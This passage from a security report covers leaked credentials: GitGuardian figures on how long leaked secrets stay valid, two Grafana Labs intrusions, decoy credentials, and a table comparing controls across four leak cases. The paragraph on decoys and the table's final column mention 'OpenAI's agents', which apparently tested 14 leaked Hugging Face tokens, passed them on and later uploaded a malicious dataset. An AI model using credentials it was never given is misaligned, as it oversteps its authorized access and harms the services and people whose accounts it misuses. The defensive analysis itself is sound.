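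| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Share still working in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The table suggests that owners who revoke a leaked secret usually do so early. Of the secrets from 2025, 23% had already stopped working, compared with 36% of those from 2022, which had been public for about three years longer. The years may differ in other ways, such as the mix of services, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the repeated test of the 2022 collection.

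GitGuardian labels secrets that no longer work "rotated", meaning that the owner replaced them, but some may have expired or belonged to closed accounts. If so, deliberate revocation is even rarer than the table implies. The figures leave out secrets that GitGuardian could not test, and a secret that still works may not give access to anything valuable. GitGuardian sells software for managing leaked secrets. Its explanation, that teams avoid replacing secrets because doing so might interrupt running programs, is plausible but does not come from the test.

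GitGuardian detected 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Secrets for AI services rose 81% to about 1.28 million. Commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained secrets about twice as often as public commits in general, although its users may work on projects that need more keys.

A team that scans only its public code will miss secrets stored elsewhere. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data occurred entirely outside code repositories, for example in workplace chat. Private repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret. Outsiders cannot get those secrets until someone steals the repository or, as in the Microsoft leak, publishes a link to a backup.

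### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or canary token, looks real but gives access to nothing useful. The owner leaves it where a thief might search, such as in a configuration file, and receives an alert if anyone tries to use it. No legitimate program uses the decoy, so an alert usually means someone has been looking through the files.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had planted thousands of decoy credentials, and one set off an alarm on April 26, 2025, according to the company's *Grafana security update* (2025). An intruder had found a flaw in an automated GitHub job that ran outsiders' code with access to the company's secrets. The intruder copied a public repository, added code that saved the job's secrets to an encrypted file, and deleted the copy to hide the activity. The intruder then used one of the stolen credentials to repeat the attack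 on four private repositories.

Grafana Labs thought the intruder wanted to collect tokens and use them later. It cited a report by the security company Mandiant that put the average delay between theft and use at 11 days. The alarm let staff disable the tokens over the weekend. The company found no changes to its code and no access to production systems or customer data. It later introduced short-lived tokens and expanded its use of decoys.

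On May 11, 2026, malicious code from a compromised software package stole credentials from Grafana Labs' automated jobs. The company noticed that day and replaced the credentials it believed were affected, but later found that it had missed one (Grafana Labs, 2026). An intruder first used that credential 60 hours after the theft and began copying the company's private repositories six hours later. The security team learned of the copying from a ransom demand on May 16, about 43 hours after the copying began. The company did not pay the ransom.

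Grafana Labs' accounts of the 2026 theft don't mention a decoy. A decoy raises an alarm only if the thief tries it, and a thief who already has a working credential may not need to try others. If the stolen credential had lasted only an hour, it would have expired long before the thief first used it. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a new token broker, a service that issues each job a short-lived credential with narrow permissions. Each repository had to switch to the broker before the company lifted its freeze on code changes.

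In the Microsoft leak, request counts could not distinguish an intruder from people downloading models, but a fake cloud key among the private files might have revealed one. The key would not have triggered an alert if the intruder only read messages or copied data. Decoys might work particularly well against agents like OpenAI's, which checked the 14 Hugging Face tokens before passing them on. If one of those tokens had been a decoy, the check could have alerted Hugging Face about 19 hours before an agent uploaded the first malicious dataset. Hugging Face would have to issue the decoys or watch for them, because a decoy's owner outside the company cannot see every attempt to use it on Hugging Face's site.

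Decoys take researchers little effort, but somebody has to record where they are and be available to respond to alarms. A colleague may also set one off by mistake, and a careful thief may recognize that one is fake.

### Controls and cases

The entries below are judgments based on the published facts. "Keys, 2025" covers the experiment-tracker keys, the Hugging Face token for about 1,000 private models, and the xAI keys.

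| Control | Microsoft leak, 2020–2023 | Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Keys, 2025 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Shorter leak, but a broken public download | Many tokens probably dead before Lasso's search | Shorter leaks | Published tokens probably dead before agents found them |
| Read-only permission | Models safe from overwriting; private files still readable | Models safe from changes; private ones still readable | Little protection for private models and data | No uploads with the 14 tokens |
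| Narrow scope | Private files protected | Fewer repositories exposed | Fewer models and projects exposed | Little effect on uploads |
| Separate account for public files | Private files protected; models still open to overwriting | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| User-bound SAS | Unsuitable for a public link | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only |
| Account keys off, or blocking expiry policy | Token disabled | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only |
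| Credentials issued to a job | No effect | Fewer tokens in automated scripts | Fewer keys in training scripts | Easier to cut off one OpenAI run |
| Secret scanning | Could have ended the leak early if staff had acted on the alert | Hugging Face could have revoked the tokens | Warnings only, unless the issuer revoked the key | Hugging Face could have revoked the 14 tokens |
| Decoy credentials | Alarm only if an intruder tried one | Alarm only if a thief tried one | Alarm only if a thief tried one | Possible alarm when agents checked the tokens |
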